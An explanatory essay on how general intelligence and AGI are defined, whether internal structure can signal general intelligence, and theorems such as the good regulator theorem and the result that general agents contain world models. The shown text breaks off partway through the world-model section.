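# Structural signs of general intelligence and the forecasting of AGI

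## General intelligence, structural properties and what counts as a sign

General intelligence is the capacity to perform or learn a very wide range of cognitive tasks, including unfamiliar ones. Humans are the standard example. A chess program lacks general intelligence, however well it plays, because it can only play chess. Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is an artificial system with general intelligence at about the human level. Researchers have long asked whether the internal structure of a brain or machine can show that it is generally intelligent, and whether anyone can forecast the arrival of AGI. The answers depend a good deal on which of the many definitions of general intelligence one uses.

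*Measuring Progress Toward AGI* (Burnell, Yamamori and colleagues, 2026) traces the term "AGI" to a 1997 paper by Mark Gubrud, who used it for systems that "rival or surpass the human brain in complexity and speed" and can do almost any work that would otherwise need a human mind. Shane Legg, now at Google DeepMind, independently coined it again in 2001. The meaning has since shifted. According to the science journalist George Musser, in *AI labs are claiming "AGI" is imminent* (2026), many people now use the term for machines far beyond the human level, which confuses generality with level of ability. The two can occur separately, since a pocket calculator is superhuman at a narrow task and the first large language models were general despite being barely articulate.

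### Five definitions

The most abstract definition comes from Legg and Hutter (2007), in *Universal Intelligence*. They boiled down a large collection of expert definitions to "an agent's ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments", and then turned that phrase into a formula:

$$\Upsilon(\pi) = \sum_{\mu \in E} 2^{-K(\mu)}\, V_{\mu}^{\pi}$$

Here π is the agent, treated as a rule for choosing the next action given everything that has happened so far. μ is one environment, which can be anything that takes in actions and returns observations and numerical rewards, such as a game or a maze. E is the set of all environments that a computer program could describe and whose total reward never exceeds 1. V is the agent's expected total reward in μ. K(μ) is the environment's Kolmogorov complexity, the length in bits of the shortest program that describes it. Each environment's expected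 reward is weighted by 2 to the power −K(μ), which halves with every extra bit, so an environment with a 10-bit description counts 1,024 times as much as one with a 20-bit description. The agent's universal intelligence, Υ, is the sum of these weighted rewards over every environment in E.

Deep Blue, IBM's world-class chess computer, scores very low because it excels in one fairly complex environment and fails nearly everywhere else. It ranks below a crude learner that keeps a table of how well each action has worked and usually repeats the best one. Nobody can compute these scores exactly, because K is not computable. Legg and Hutter justify the weighting by Occam's razor, the preference for the simplest hypothesis that fits the data. *A Decision Theoretic Perspective on Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) rejects that justification but welcomes the emphasis on many environments. Legg and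 Hutter also point out that it is unclear how well a human would score. Much of the brain is specialised for input from human senses, and some learning algorithms might not be far behind on this scale.

Chollet (2019) argues in *On the Measure of Intelligence* that this specialisation is a reason to give up on a universal scale. People find their way easily in two dimensions, less easily in three and hardly at all in four, so even human intelligence is general only over a certain range of tasks. Chollet defines intelligence as how efficiently a system acquires new skills across such a range, given its priors (the knowledge it starts with), its experience (how much practice it gets) and how difficult it is to generalise from that practice to later situations. If two systems start with the same knowledge and practise for the same time on tasks they could not have known in advance, the more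 intelligent one ends up more skilled. Skill alone is weak evidence of intelligence, because developers can raise it as much as they like with training data or hand-coded knowledge. Chollet's test, a set of visual puzzles called the Abstraction and Reasoning Corpus (ARC), therefore draws only on knowledge that humans plausibly have from birth, such as the idea of an object or of a small number.

Morris, Sohl-Dickstein and colleagues (2023) at Google DeepMind grade performance and generality separately in *Position*, the paper that introduced the "Levels of AGI". A "Competent" system does at least as well as the median skilled adult, an "Expert" one reaches the 90th percentile, an "Exceptional" one reaches the 99th, and a "Superhuman" one outperforms everyone. To count as general, a system has to reach its level on most of a wide range of non-physical tasks, including learning new skills.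 AlphaFold, which predicts protein shapes, is superhuman but narrow. The ChatGPT of 2023 was general but only "Emerging", the level for performance around that of an unskilled person. Morris and colleagues think "Competent AGI" best matches what most earlier writers meant by AGI.

*Levels of AGI* (2023) leaves open which tasks belong on the list and what share of them a system must master. It also has only two levels of generality, narrow and general. According to the survey *Defining AI Agents* (2026), Kasirzadeh and Gabriel object to this and propose five levels instead. Also at Google DeepMind, Burnell and colleagues compare systems across ten mental faculties, from perception to social cognition, with a representative sample of adults who have finished secondary school. For a task like programming, that standard is much lower than the 2023 one, which counted only people who can program.

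OpenAI's charter defines AGI economically, as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work". This definition usefully suggests something to measure. Morris and colleagues object that some abilities, such as emotional intelligence, have no clear price, and that law or custom might keep a capable system from doing such work. In *Our principles* (2026), OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, restated the company's mission in terms of AGI but did not define the term.

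Psychologists had a concept of general intelligence long before the debate about AGI. Charles Spearman found that people who do well on one kind of mental test tend to do well on others, and he named the general factor behind these correlations *g*. In the Cattell-Horn-Carroll theory, the dominant model today, *g* is at the top of a hierarchy, with broad abilities such as reasoning and memory below it and dozens of narrow ones at the bottom. *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI* (2026) notes that the AI debate has, surprisingly, made little reference to this literature.

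An exception is *A Definition of AGI* (2025), by Hendrycks and colleagues, which counts a system as AGI if it at least equals a well-educated adult in both the breadth of its mental abilities and its skill at using them. It takes its list of abilities from psychology but doesn't use the general factor, *g*, which describes how scores vary together across many test-takers and sets no threshold that a single machine could pass. Instead, it averages a system's scores on ten abilities, with 100% signifying AGI. GPT-4, from 2023, scored 27% and GPT-5, from 2025, scored 58%. A plain average lets strengths make up for weaknesses, so *A Coherence-Based Measure of AGI* (Fourati, 2025) recalculated the results with a range of averages that penalise imbalance increasingly heavily. GPT-5 dropped to 24% on the same ability scores, largely because it had a zero for storing long-term memories.

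### One system, several verdicts

Suppose developers train a system called Clerk on detailed records of nearly every job in the economy and then freeze it, so that its later experience doesn't change how it works. The training is so broad that ordinary work rarely contains anything new to Clerk, and it outperforms people at most paid work. But if someone teaches it a newly invented card game, it plays no better after a thousand hands than after the first.

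Clerk is AGI by the definition in OpenAI's charter. By Chollet's definition it has very little intelligence, because its skill comes from the data its developers used to train it. On the DeepMind levels it would do very well on most tasks, but Morris and colleagues call the ability to learn new tasks a key prerequisite for generality, so Clerk would have to be classed as narrow, alongside AlphaFold. This lends some support to Kasirzadeh and Gabriel's complaint. Legg and Hutter's formula ranks systems without setting a pass mark, and Clerk would lose points in all the simple environments where even the table-keeping learner improves with practice. If Clerk had perfect scores on nine of Hendrycks and colleagues' ten abilities and a zero for memory storage, its plain average would be 90%, but its harmonic mean, the strictest average in Fourati's range, would be practically zero.

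Clerk may be impossible, since perhaps no system could do most jobs without learning on the job. The definitions would then conflict less in practice than on paper, but they already give different results for real systems. Aguilera Briones (2026), in *Definitional alignment before capability alignment*, took the claim that current AI is AGI because it beats a well-educated adult at many cognitive tasks, and checked it against five families of definition using evidence from 2024 and 2025. Only the family based purely on task performance supported the claim. The DeepMind levels, the psychological approach and Chollet's approach did not, and the economic definition was inconclusive for lack of evidence that AI was replacing labour. Aguilera Briones chose and scored the definitions alone, so another judge might choose or score some of them differently.

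### Structure and behaviour

All five definitions are behavioural, meaning that they concern what a system does when someone tests or uses it. A structural property is a feature of a system's internal organisation. Examples are a memory that lasts between sessions, connections that feed a network's output back into it, and a world model, which is information inside an agent that can be used to predict how its environment responds to its actions.

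These definitions leave out structure deliberately. Legg and Hutter point out that their formula puts no limits on an agent's internal workings. Morris and colleagues make "capabilities, not processes" the first of their six principles, although they add that research into the inner workings of networks may one day make process-based measures possible. Gubrud's original definition did include a structural element, a comparison with the brain's complexity, but Morris and colleagues see no need for it because the networks behind modern language models succeed without learning the way humans do. Chollet's definition is a partial exception, because applying it requires knowing what the developers built in and how much data they used, as well as the test results.

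No structural property, therefore, is general intelligence by definition, and anyone who proposes one as a sign has to supply the link by argument or evidence. Dhar, Oldenburg and Søgaard (2025), in *On the Measure of a Model*, doubt that there is much of a link to find. They contrast generality, which is breadth of performance, with "realism", the view that some hidden inner property explains the breadth, and they argue that evaluation needs only generality. This seems right about evaluation, since we can learn how a model does across many tasks by testing it on many tasks. But it does not show that the inner property is missing, and a structural sign requires less than realism, because a feature that regularly accompanies breadth would be enough even if it did not cause it.

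A language model usually runs inside a harness, the software that supplies its memory, tools and instructions. Burnell and colleagues recommend testing the model and harness together. They acknowledge that a model's measured intelligence then depends on its harness, even though the model itself stays the same. Structural properties also depend on what counts as the system, since a model with no lasting memory can be part of a system that has it.

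### When a feature is a sign

A property is necessary for general intelligence if nothing can be generally intelligent without it, and sufficient if everything that has it is generally intelligent. Tests for AGI are mostly useful for ruling it out. Morris and colleagues write that to show a system is not an AGI at a given level, one only has to find tasks that people can typically do and the system cannot. Passing a test is less conclusive, because any list of tasks leaves others out. According to the AGI Society's *Evaluating Recent Claims of AGI* (2026), the organisation behind the current version of Chollet's puzzles cautions that even a saturated score on them would not prove AGI.

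Necessary properties can be useless as signs. Every generally intelligent system needs a supply of energy, and so does a toaster. What makes a feature an indicator is that it is commoner in general systems than in narrow ones, and Bayes' rule gives the size of the effect. Write G for "the system is general", N for "the system is narrow" and F for "the system has the feature". Then

$$P(G \mid F) = \frac{P(F \mid G)\,P(G)}{P(F \mid G)\,P(G) + P(F \mid N)\,P(N)}$$

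The left side is the probability that a system is general once someone has found the feature in it. P(G) is the prior, the probability before anyone looked for the feature.

Suppose that 100 of 1,000 systems are general, so that the prior is 10%, and that all 100 have the feature. If half of the 900 narrow systems also have it, then 550 systems have it in total, and finding it in a system raises the probability that the system is general from 10% to about 18%. If only 1% of the narrow systems have it, the total is 109, and the probability rises to about 92%. The two cases differ only in how common the feature is among narrow systems. In both, the feature is necessary for general intelligence, so its absence would rule general intelligence out.

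An indicator need not be a necessary feature of general intelligence. If only 40 of the 100 general systems had the feature, along with the same 9 narrow ones, finding it would still raise the probability of generality to about 82%, but its absence would be only weak evidence against generality.

The frequencies are hard to estimate, and they depend on which systems one counts. Chollet's discussion of chess shows that skill at the game is a fair sign of general intelligence among people, who must learn it using abilities that would serve for much else, but not among machines, because engineers can program it directly. A structural feature might likewise separate the brains of more and less intelligent animals but also appear in many narrow programs, especially once engineers start copying it on purpose. The frequency among general systems is also hard to estimate, given that Hendrycks and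 colleagues call humans the only existing example. The choice of definition also decides which systems are in which group. Clerk is general under OpenAI's charter and narrow under the DeepMind levels, so the definition determines which group's frequencies include the features of its design.

### Three claims

The most direct claim about signs of AGI is that some structural property indicates general intelligence. Supporting this claim requires a property that general systems usually have and narrow ones seldom do, and a reason to expect the pattern to hold in machines as well as brains.

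Another claim treats test scores as the sign, holding that progress on narrow tasks, such as chess or protein folding, predicts general capability. Chess is evidence against this, because chess programs surpassed the best human players without becoming more capable at other tasks. A common factor in AI systems' scores across different tasks would support the claim.

Another claim is that people will recognise the arrival of AGI only afterwards. A group of researchers has argued in *Nature* that, by reasonable standards, generally intelligent machines already exist (reported by Daily Nous in *Is Artificial General Intelligence Here?*), but others disagree. The claim about recognition is false if some sign, inside a system or in its behaviour, could indicate in advance that AGI is highly likely to arrive. It would be trivially true if people settled on a definition of AGI only after it arrived.

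## Philosophical arguments that intelligence requires a particular structure

Philosophers and AI researchers have proposed several structures as necessary for general intelligence. Some try to work out what any system would need to handle many unfamiliar tasks, while others start from the features that humans have. Most arguments combine the two approaches. A requirement that follows from the idea of generality also applies to machines, but one drawn from humans may apply only to humans.

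### Symbols

The best-known candidate is the ability to manipulate symbols. In their Turing Award lecture, *Computer Science as Empirical Inquiry*, Newell and Simon (1976) proposed that a physical symbol system "has the necessary and sufficient means for general intelligent action". Such a system contains physical patterns, called symbols, which it arranges into larger expressions that it can create, change, copy and destroy. An expression can stand for an object, in which case the system can use the expression to affect the object or to behave in ways that depend on the object. An expression can also stand for one of the system's own processes, which the system can then carry out. Every general-purpose computer comes close to this description.

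Newell and Simon used "necessary" to mean that any generally intelligent system would turn out on analysis to be a symbol system, and "sufficient" to mean that anyone with a large enough symbol system could organise it to be generally intelligent. They called the hypothesis "an empirical generalization and not a theorem". Their evidence for sufficiency was twenty years of programs that solved puzzles, scheduled work and played chess. Their evidence for necessity was that psychologists had successfully modelled problem-solving as symbol manipulation in one species, humans, and that no rival theory was equally specific as of 1975.

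What the hypothesis claims also depends on what counts as a symbol. If the 0s and 1s in a computer's memory count, it amounts to little more than the claim that intelligence can run on a digital machine. The computer scientists David Touretzky and Dean Pomerleau, quoted in the encyclopedia article *Physical symbol system*, thought that only a dualist or "some other sort of mystic" would deny that symbols in this sense are sufficient for intelligence. But every neural network and every chess program on a digital computer then uses symbols, so their presence is useless as an indicator of general intelligence. If a symbol has to be a distinct item that stands for something, like the word "cat" in a database of animals, the hypothesis is more informative and more doubtful. A language model takes in and puts out pieces of words, but in between it works on long lists of numbers to which no programmer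 assigned a meaning. Such networks are the alternative to symbol systems that Newell and Simon could not find, unless training produces something inside them that functions as symbols.

In *Intelligence without Representation* (1991), the MIT roboticist Rodney Brooks disputed the claim that a particular structure is necessary. His robots had no central model of their surroundings. One layer of control kept the robot from hitting things, another made it wander, and a third sent it toward distant places. Each layer linked sensing directly to action, and higher layers could override lower ones. The robot didn't need a stored description of the room because it could sense the room directly. Brooks also argued that evolution took billions of years to produce animals that perceive and move well, but comparatively little time to get from there to human reasoning. He concluded that perceiving and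 moving are the hard part.

Brooks's robots show that a machine can cope with a busy office without symbols for the things in it, but not that such a machine could be generally intelligent. Brooks was aiming for insect-level intelligence, and he left open how complex behaviour could become without central representations. Designing a bridge requires reasoning about something that can't be observed because it doesn't exist yet. Several theorems, which the next section examines, imply that sufficiently general agents must contain world models. As for Brooks's argument from evolution, machines need not acquire abilities in the order that evolution produced them, since language models learned to discuss law and chemistry before machines could reliably clear a table.

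### Systematic thought

A more detailed argument for symbols appeared when neural networks became popular again in the 1980s. Fodor and Pylyshyn (1988), in *Connectionism and Cognitive Architecture*, were arguing against connectionism, the view that the mind is a network of simple units joined by weighted links. Their argument from systematicity runs as follows:

1. Anyone who can think that John loves the girl can also think that the girl loves John.
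2. The best explanation is that the two thoughts consist of the same parts in different arrangements, as the two sentences do.
3. Representations in a connectionist network don't have parts in this sense. One unit can excite or inhibit another, but it cannot be the subject or object of a thought.
4. So the mind, at the level that psychology describes, is not a connectionist network.

Fodor and Pylyshyn contrast knowing a language with memorising a huge phrase book. Someone could memorise one page of the book without the others, and so could say that Granny's cat is on Uncle Arthur's mat but not that Uncle Arthur's cat is on Granny's. Native speakers never have such gaps. A network might represent sentences with a set of features such as "John is the lover" and "Mary is the loved one". But if John loves Mary and Bill hates Sally, a set that records only who loves, who hates and who is the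 object of either feeling would be the same if John loved Sally and Bill hated Mary. Adding a feature for every possible combination would take about as many features as there are sentences.

Fodor and Pylyshyn conceded that a network could implement a symbol system, as transistors do. The philosopher Brian McLaughlin turns this into a dilemma in *Systematicity redux*. If connectionists can't explain systematicity, their theory of the mind is inadequate, and if they explain it by building a symbol system out of a network, they have not offered an alternative to symbol systems.

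The philosopher Kenneth Aizawa objected to explaining systematic thought by shared parts. Eponon, Batyrshin and colleagues (2026), in *How Psychological Learning Paradigms Shaped and Constrained Artificial Intelligence*, retell his example of a symbol-manipulating machine whose program lets it write "John loves Mary" but forbids "Mary loves John". The machine's representations have parts, but it is not systematic. Symbols and networks both make systematic thought possible, but neither guarantees it. Aizawa compares both theories to Ptolemy's astronomy, which needed an extra rule to keep Mercury and Venus close to the Sun in the sky. In Copernicus's system, their closeness to the Sun follows from the layout of the planets.

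In 2018, Brenden Lake and Marco Baroni taught neural networks simple commands such as "walk twice" and "jump", then asked for "jump twice", which the networks nearly always got wrong. In *Human-like systematic generalization through a meta-learning neural network* (2023), they trained a standard transformer, the type of network behind modern language models, on a long series of small invented languages. The words' meanings kept changing, so the network had to work them out from a few examples and recombine them to do well. Given a new language, it gave the systematic answer about as often as people did, roughly four times in five. It still failed on sentence structures more complex than those it had practised on.

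A defender of Fodor and Pylyshyn can say that the training turned the network into an implementation of a symbol system. This may be right, but it makes the architecture a poor sign of general intelligence, because the same design can be systematic or unsystematic depending on its training. An inspector would have to look at what the network had learned, or test it. Eponon and colleagues consider such training a patch, like Ptolemy's extra rule, and cite tests in which models that solved competition mathematics had trouble chaining two school problems together. The tests are good evidence that those models had this weakness, but only weak evidence that their architecture was responsible, since later models of the same basic type have managed much longer chains of reasoning.

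Part of the requirement follows from the idea of generality. A finite system that faces an endless variety of tasks cannot store a separate answer to each, so it has to build answers from reusable parts. But the perfect symmetry by which anyone who can understand "John loves the girl" can also understand "the girl loves John" is an observation about people, and a general system might lack it in places.

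### Block's machine

In *Psychologism and Behaviorism*, Block (1981) argued that a system could behave intelligently in every test and still lack intelligence because of what is inside it. He rejected the view that intelligence, at least in conversation, is the capacity to respond sensibly to whatever anyone says.

Block asks us to imagine programmers who list every conversation that two parties could type in an hour in which one party's replies all make sense. The list is enormous but finite, because the hour limits how long each conversation can be. To keep the replies consistent, the programmers might write down what Block's Aunt Bertha would say. When a judge types a sentence, the machine finds all the conversations on the list that begin with it, picks one at random and types the next line. After the judge replies, it searches for conversations that begin with all three lines, and so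 on. The machine can respond sensibly to anything for an hour, but according to Block it has "the intelligence of a toaster". If it makes a clever pun, the credit belongs to the programmer who thought of it. Block concludes that whether behaviour is intelligent depends partly on how the system produces it.

Stuart Shieber, a computer scientist at Harvard, thinks the best argument against behavioural tests of intelligence is that a machine could pass them with memorised answers, but he thinks the argument fails (*In Support of Behavioral Tests of Intelligence*, 2015). In *There Can Be No Turing-Test–Passing Memorizing Machines* (2014), he argues that the laws of nature rule out such a machine. He calculates the longest test it could pass given the age of the universe, then shortens the estimate to account for the time signals take to travel. The number of replies the machine needs grows exponentially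 with the length of the test. For example, if the judge had only 1,000 sentences to choose from at each turn, the machine would need 1,000 replies for the first turn, a million for the second and 10<sup>81</sup> for the 27th, more than the number of atoms in the observable universe.

Block only needs the machine to be conceivable, because his claim is about the concept of intelligence. Shieber's reply matters more for judging whether a real system is intelligent. If no physical system can pass a long and varied conversational test by looking up whole replies, passing one is strong evidence that the system works in some other way. A language model with a trillion parameters is far too small to contain Block's list. It could easily contain the answers to a particular exam, though, so Block's worry remains serious for tests with fixed questions.

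The philosopher Hanoch Ben-Yami argues in *Behaviorism and psychologism* that the machine's linguistic behaviour, not its internal processes, reveals its lack of intelligence. If he is right, the example doesn't show that structure matters.

Even if Block is right, he has ruled out only one way of producing behaviour. He says his machine lacks a certain "richness" of information processing, but admits he cannot say much about what that richness is. He also thinks it would be chauvinism to deny that Martians were intelligent merely because their minds worked differently from ours. The resulting requirement is that a system must do more than look up whole responses. This requirement comes from the idea of generality, but chess programs also meet it.

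### Many parts or one leap

In *Levels of Organization in General Intelligence*, Yudkowsky (2002) described intelligence as a "supersystem" of many specialised subsystems that depend on each other. He compared them to organs, since removing part of a mind might stop it working altogether, as removing the heart kills a person. He accused AI researchers of "physics envy", the hope that a single principle such as logic or parallel processing would explain intelligence. His reasons were that the human brain has many distinct areas, that evolution has no particular tendency to build things on simple principles, and that AI projects based on a single idea had disappointed.

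Yudkowsky cautioned that humans "are not good examples of minds-in-general", and that having many parts helps only if they are the right parts. He also noticed a weakness in his argument that intelligence requires senses because attempts to build it without them had failed. By the same reasoning, intelligence would require two legs, since nobody had built an intelligence without legs.

He also argues that differences between people are a poor guide to what intelligence requires. If the genes for five essential parts of the eye each occurred independently in 20% of the population, only one person in 3,125 would have a complete eye. Complex machinery therefore has to be nearly universal in a species, and the differences that make one person cleverer than another are minor variations on it.

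Developers build modern language models by repeating one fairly simple design many times and training it mainly to predict text, and the early models had no senses. Yet these models turned out far more general than the systems Yudkowsky was criticising. This refutes the idea that designers must plan the subsystems in advance, but a general system may still have to end up with many specialised parts, which training may create.

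In *The Beginning of Infinity* (2011), the physicist David Deutsch describes cases in which gradual improvements suddenly gave a system a much wider reach. Roman numerals need new symbols for ever larger numbers, while ten digits and a rule about their position can express any whole number. Deutsch believes that people crossed a similar threshold when they became able to create new explanations. He argues that this ability has no partial form, because a mind that can explain anything at all is limited only by memory and speed, and it can increase both with tools. In his view, an ordinary program works because its programmers already understood the task, so adding more such programs adds skills but never the ability to create explanations. The number of narrow skills a machine has therefore doesn't measure how close it is to general intelligence.

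Deutsch's claim that the ability to explain is all or nothing is hard to check. Humans have explained a great deal, but this doesn't show that they could explain everything, and a child or an ape might be able to explain some things but not others. Deutsch's examples also suggest that people can reach a threshold by improving something for limited purposes, as happened with numerals. Progress on narrow tasks could then lead to general intelligence even if it were a poor measure of how far away it is.

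Language models don't fit Deutsch's picture of ordinary programs well. Nobody programmed their skills one at a time, and a single course of training produced many skills that their developers had not understood beforehand. Deutsch could answer that the models rearrange explanations from human writing. That answer is harder to defend now that AI systems have proved theorems that no mathematician had proved, although he might require new explanations rather than new proofs. His view offers no structural sign of general intelligence, because he thinks nobody yet knows how the crucial ability works.

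### The same ability in different machines

One objection to all such requirements is multiple realisability, the idea that physically different systems can have the same mental state or ability. Block and Fodor used it in 1972 against the theory that each type of psychological state is a type of physical state. If a person and a machine could share a belief, the belief could not be a particular pattern of activity in nerve cells. By the same reasoning, intelligence need not involve a cortex, and some birds behave intelligently with brains laid out quite differently from ours.

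The objection from multiple realisability works well against requirements about materials and anatomy. It is weaker against requirements about organisation, because systems made of different materials can be organised in the same way. Pendulum clocks and quartz clocks share hardly any parts, but both count regular oscillations. A sundial keeps time without an oscillator, though someone who had seen only the other two might conclude that one was necessary. The objection makes it likely that some possible minds similarly lack the organisation found in the minds we know. It doesn't establish how common such minds are, and an indicator can still be useful if it has a few exceptions.

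Bennett (2025), in *What The F\*ck Is Artificial General Intelligence?*, goes further and argues that no feature of software alone can settle how intelligent a system is. Let f₁ be a program, f₂ the hardware that turns the program into behaviour, and f₃ the environment, including the people who decide whether the behaviour counts as success. Whether the system succeeds is then

$$f_3(f_2(f_1))$$

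and changing either the hardware or the environment can change the result. Suppose that a program sends the signal 1 whenever it reaches a junction in a maze. One robot turns left on receiving a 1 and gets out, while another turns right and gets stuck. The program is the same in both. Bennett calls the habit of treating intelligence as a property of the program "computational dualism", after Descartes's separation of mind and body.

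He applies the point to Legg and Hutter's formula, which gives more weight to environments with shorter descriptions. The length of a description depends on the language used to write it, and choosing a language amounts to choosing an imaginary computer. A suitable choice makes any agent optimal under the formula, because it gives the shortest descriptions to the environments where that agent does well.

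Bennett's argument is a good reason to distrust claims that a program has a certain amount of intelligence in itself. Bennett concludes that claims about success based on the program alone are pointless, but this is too strong for practical purposes. A chess program makes the same moves on any computer that runs it correctly and gives it enough time, and the environment people usually care about is the human world. Once the hardware and environment are specified, features of the software can be informative. The argument does mean that anyone proposing a structural sign should state which body, tools and surroundings it assumes.

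### Reasoning from one example

Humans are the only undisputed case of general intelligence, so people who want to know what it requires tend to study humans. The trouble is that humans have a great many traits. Suppose there is a 10% chance that some trait is necessary for general intelligence, and that if it isn't, there is still an 80% chance that evolution would have given it to us for other reasons. Finding the trait in humans then raises the probability that it is necessary to

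$$\frac{0.1}{0.1 + 0.9 \times 0.8} \approx 12\%$$

Even this small gain disappears if researchers consider the trait only because humans have it, since they were then certain to find it in humans. A case of intelligence without the trait is much more informative. For example, people blind from birth show that general intelligence doesn't require sight.

*What General Intelligence Requires* (Bakshi, 2026) proposes 23 "structural constraints", including causal reasoning, curiosity, a body, a continuous identity and the ability to take part in institutions. Bakshi, who works at a law firm in New Delhi, drew up 30 candidates using AI research, anthropology, law, economics and science fiction, then merged or dropped some. To stay on the list, a constraint needed support from at least two independent traditions other than fiction. It also had to be necessary, meaning that a system without it would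 fail in some significant class of domains.

Bakshi admits working from "a sample of one", and relies on the test of necessity to separate what any general intelligence needs from what humans happen to have. But applying the test requires either a proof or another example of general intelligence. Agreement between disciplines is a poor substitute, because anthropologists, lawyers and economists all study the same species. Bakshi concedes that the case for necessity is stronger for causal reasoning, and for connecting symbols to the world, than for having a body or social intelligence. The argument that generality requires causal reasoning is the strongest, since an agent that acts in unfamiliar situations has to predict what its actions will do. The argument for the legal constraints is much weaker, because a system that cannot be a witness or sign a contract may lack only legal standing.

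The paper's main thesis is that no single advance in architecture can produce AGI, because the constraints belong to different levels of description and do not reduce to one another. This conclusion doesn't follow, because a single change to how developers build or train a system could satisfy several unrelated constraints. Economics doesn't reduce to meteorology, for example, but one drought can change both the weather records and the price of bread. Bakshi writes that advances in language models have not led to advances in robots' control of their bodies, but robot-control systems such as RT-2 have a language model at their core.

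Bakshi also makes five testable predictions. One is that progress in connecting symbols to the world will not carry over to causal reasoning. This prediction fails if scores on the two correlate above 0.7 across at least ten families of models within a year. The predictions are a strength of the paper, but they test whether the constraints are independent of each other, not whether general intelligence needs any of them.

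Some of the constraints also change as AI improves. Bakshi accepts that AI systems now routinely keep memories between sessions, but counts these as external storage and requires a model to revise its own weights as it goes along. A system must keep new information somewhere to learn an unfamiliar task, but the idea of generality doesn't imply that it must keep that information in its weights.

Subasioglu and Subasioglu (2025) give the other list in *From Mimicry to True Intelligence (TI)*, and grade each system by how many of the list's five components it has. They judged four kinds of system from published descriptions. Two were modern models, one a leading language model that also handles images and the other a robot-control model, and two were the cognitive architectures Soar and LIDA. Cognitive architectures are programs that researchers design by hand to model a whole mind.

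| Component | Language model | Robot-control model | Soar | LIDA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Senses combined through the system's own action | No | Yes | Partial | Partial |
| Built-in drives that generate goals | No | No | No | Partial |
| Knowledge that the system can revise piece by piece | No | No | Yes | Yes |
| Specialised modules that influence each other | Partial | Partial | Yes | Yes |
| An executive that monitors and directs thought | Partial | No | Yes | Yes |
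| Level | 1 at most | 1 to 2 | 3 | 3 |

Soar and LIDA rank higher than the modern models, although Subasioglu and Subasioglu call the modern models "incomparably more capable". They accept that capability and architectural completeness have diverged, and regard showing this as the purpose of the comparison. In their view, benchmark scores don't separate a system's ability from what it happened to see in training, and don't help researchers decide what to build. Their levels measure human-like intelligence, which is about how a system thinks, rather than human-level intelligence, which is about how well it thinks.

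The levels therefore cannot serve as a sign of general intelligence. Subasioglu and Subasioglu claim that all five components are necessary for what they call True Intelligence, but they stipulate what that term means. They cite the brain as evidence about which architectural features "suffice", but one working example cannot show that every part of its design is necessary. If their verdicts are right, a high level is currently more common among the less general systems, so finding one in a new machine would be a reason to expect that machine to be less general.

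## Theorems about what a general agent must contain

A proof that every competent agent must have a certain structure would avoid the problem of reasoning from one example, because it would apply to any agent that met its assumptions, human or not. Several such proofs exist, most of them about world models. How much they establish depends on their definitions of "competence" and "model".

### The good regulator theorem

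A regulator is anything that keeps an outcome steady despite disturbances. In the thermostat example from *a straightforward explanation of the good regulator theorem*, the disturbance is the changing temperature outdoors, the regulator is the thermostat and the outcome is the temperature of the room. Conant and Ashby (1970), in *Every Good Regulator of a System Must Be a Model*, measured a regulator's success by the entropy of the outcome:

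$$H(Z) = -\sum_{z} p(z)\log p(z)$$

Here p(z) is the probability of outcome z. Entropy is zero if the same outcome always occurs, and it rises as the outcomes become more varied. The best regulators are those whose outcomes have the lowest entropy.

Conant and Ashby proved that the simplest of the best regulators, meaning those that minimise the entropy of outcomes, assigns exactly one action to each state of the system. If a regulator sometimes took different actions in the same state, and those actions led to different outcomes, it could lower the entropy by favouring the outcome that was already more common overall. All the actions that a best regulator takes in a given state must therefore lead to the same outcome, so a simpler regulator could always take the same one and do equally well. Conant and Ashby regarded this rule for choosing actions as a model of the system, because the regulator's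 actions correspond to the system's states. They concluded that a brain that regulates successfully and efficiently must learn by forming models of its environment.

The proof is sound, but "model" means less in it than readers would expect. Wentworth (2021), in *Fixing The Good Regulator Theorem*, called the paper's title and summary perhaps "the most misleading" of any mathematics paper he had seen. The blog post *good regulator theorem* (2021) explains that Conant and Ashby's "model" is what AI researchers call a policy, a rule for choosing actions, and that such a rule can be trivial. For example, a regulator might control the drain of a garden tank that fills with rain. If it always leaves the drain open, the tank is empty after every storm and the entropy is zero. By Conant and Ashby's definition, this regulator is a model of the rain, even though it does the same thing whatever the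 weather.

Thobani's *A Triviality Worry for the Internal Model Principle* makes the same objection to this theorem and to a related principle in control engineering. In Thobani's view, a real internal model has to make predictions that represent variables in the system and that the agent can use. *The Algorithmic Regulator* (2025) replaces entropy with Kolmogorov complexity. Under this definition, a good regulator makes the system's output simpler than it would otherwise be, and the open drain does well by that standard too.

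### How an agent's choices reveal a world model

*General agents contain world models* (Richens, Abel and colleagues, 2025) proves a stronger theorem by requiring more of the agent. The environment has a finite number of states, and each action leads from one state to another with a fixed probability. The agent can always see which state it is in and can eventually reach any state from any other. A world model is a set of estimates of all these transition probabilities, with a limit on their error.

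For example, a robot might face a closed door with an unreliable button. One of the transition probabilities, P, is the probability that pressing the button opens the door. A goal is a sequence of sub-goals, such as reaching the door, pressing the button and then going through. The number of sub-goals, n, is the goal's depth. Goals can also offer alternatives, such as "either repair the machine or find an engineer and report the fault".

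The agent need not be perfect. It has a failure rate of δ if, for every goal up to depth n, its probability of success is at least (1 − δ) times the highest probability any agent could achieve. If the best possible agent would achieve a goal half the time, an agent with a failure rate of 0.2 must achieve it at least 40% of the time.

The proof turns the agent's choices into measurements of P:

1. Give the robot an either-or goal. It can raise its left arm and then press the button ten times, in which case it succeeds if the door opens at most k times. Or it can raise its right arm and then press the button ten times, in which case it succeeds if the door opens more than k times.
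2. See which arm it raises. The robot can't change how reliable the button is, so it can only choose the likelier alternative.
3. Repeat this for every k from 0 to 10, and find the lowest k for which the robot chooses "at most k".
4. Divide that k by ten to get an estimate of P.

Suppose P is 0.7. The probability that the door opens at most six times is about 35%, and the probability that it opens at most seven times is about 62%. A perfect robot bets on "more than k" up to k = 6 and switches at k = 7, so an observer can get an estimate of exactly 0.7 without looking inside the robot or asking it for a probability. A robot with a failure rate of 0.5 might switch at 6, 7 or 8.

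By repeating the procedure for every state, action and outcome, one can reconstruct the whole world model. Richens and colleagues prove that the error of each estimate is at most

$$\left|\hat{P} - P\right| \le \sqrt{\frac{2P(1-P)}{(n-1)(1-\delta)}}$$

where P̂ is the estimate. Each attempt involves two sub-goals (pressing the button at the closed door, and getting the required result), and raising an arm adds one more, so N attempts need a goal of depth 2N + 1. If P = 0.5 and δ = 0.2, the top of the fraction is 0.5. At depth 11, which allows five attempts, the bottom is 10 × 0.8 = 8 and the bound is 0.25. It falls to 0.079 at depth 101, with 50 attempts, and to 0.025 at depth 1,001, with 500 attempts.

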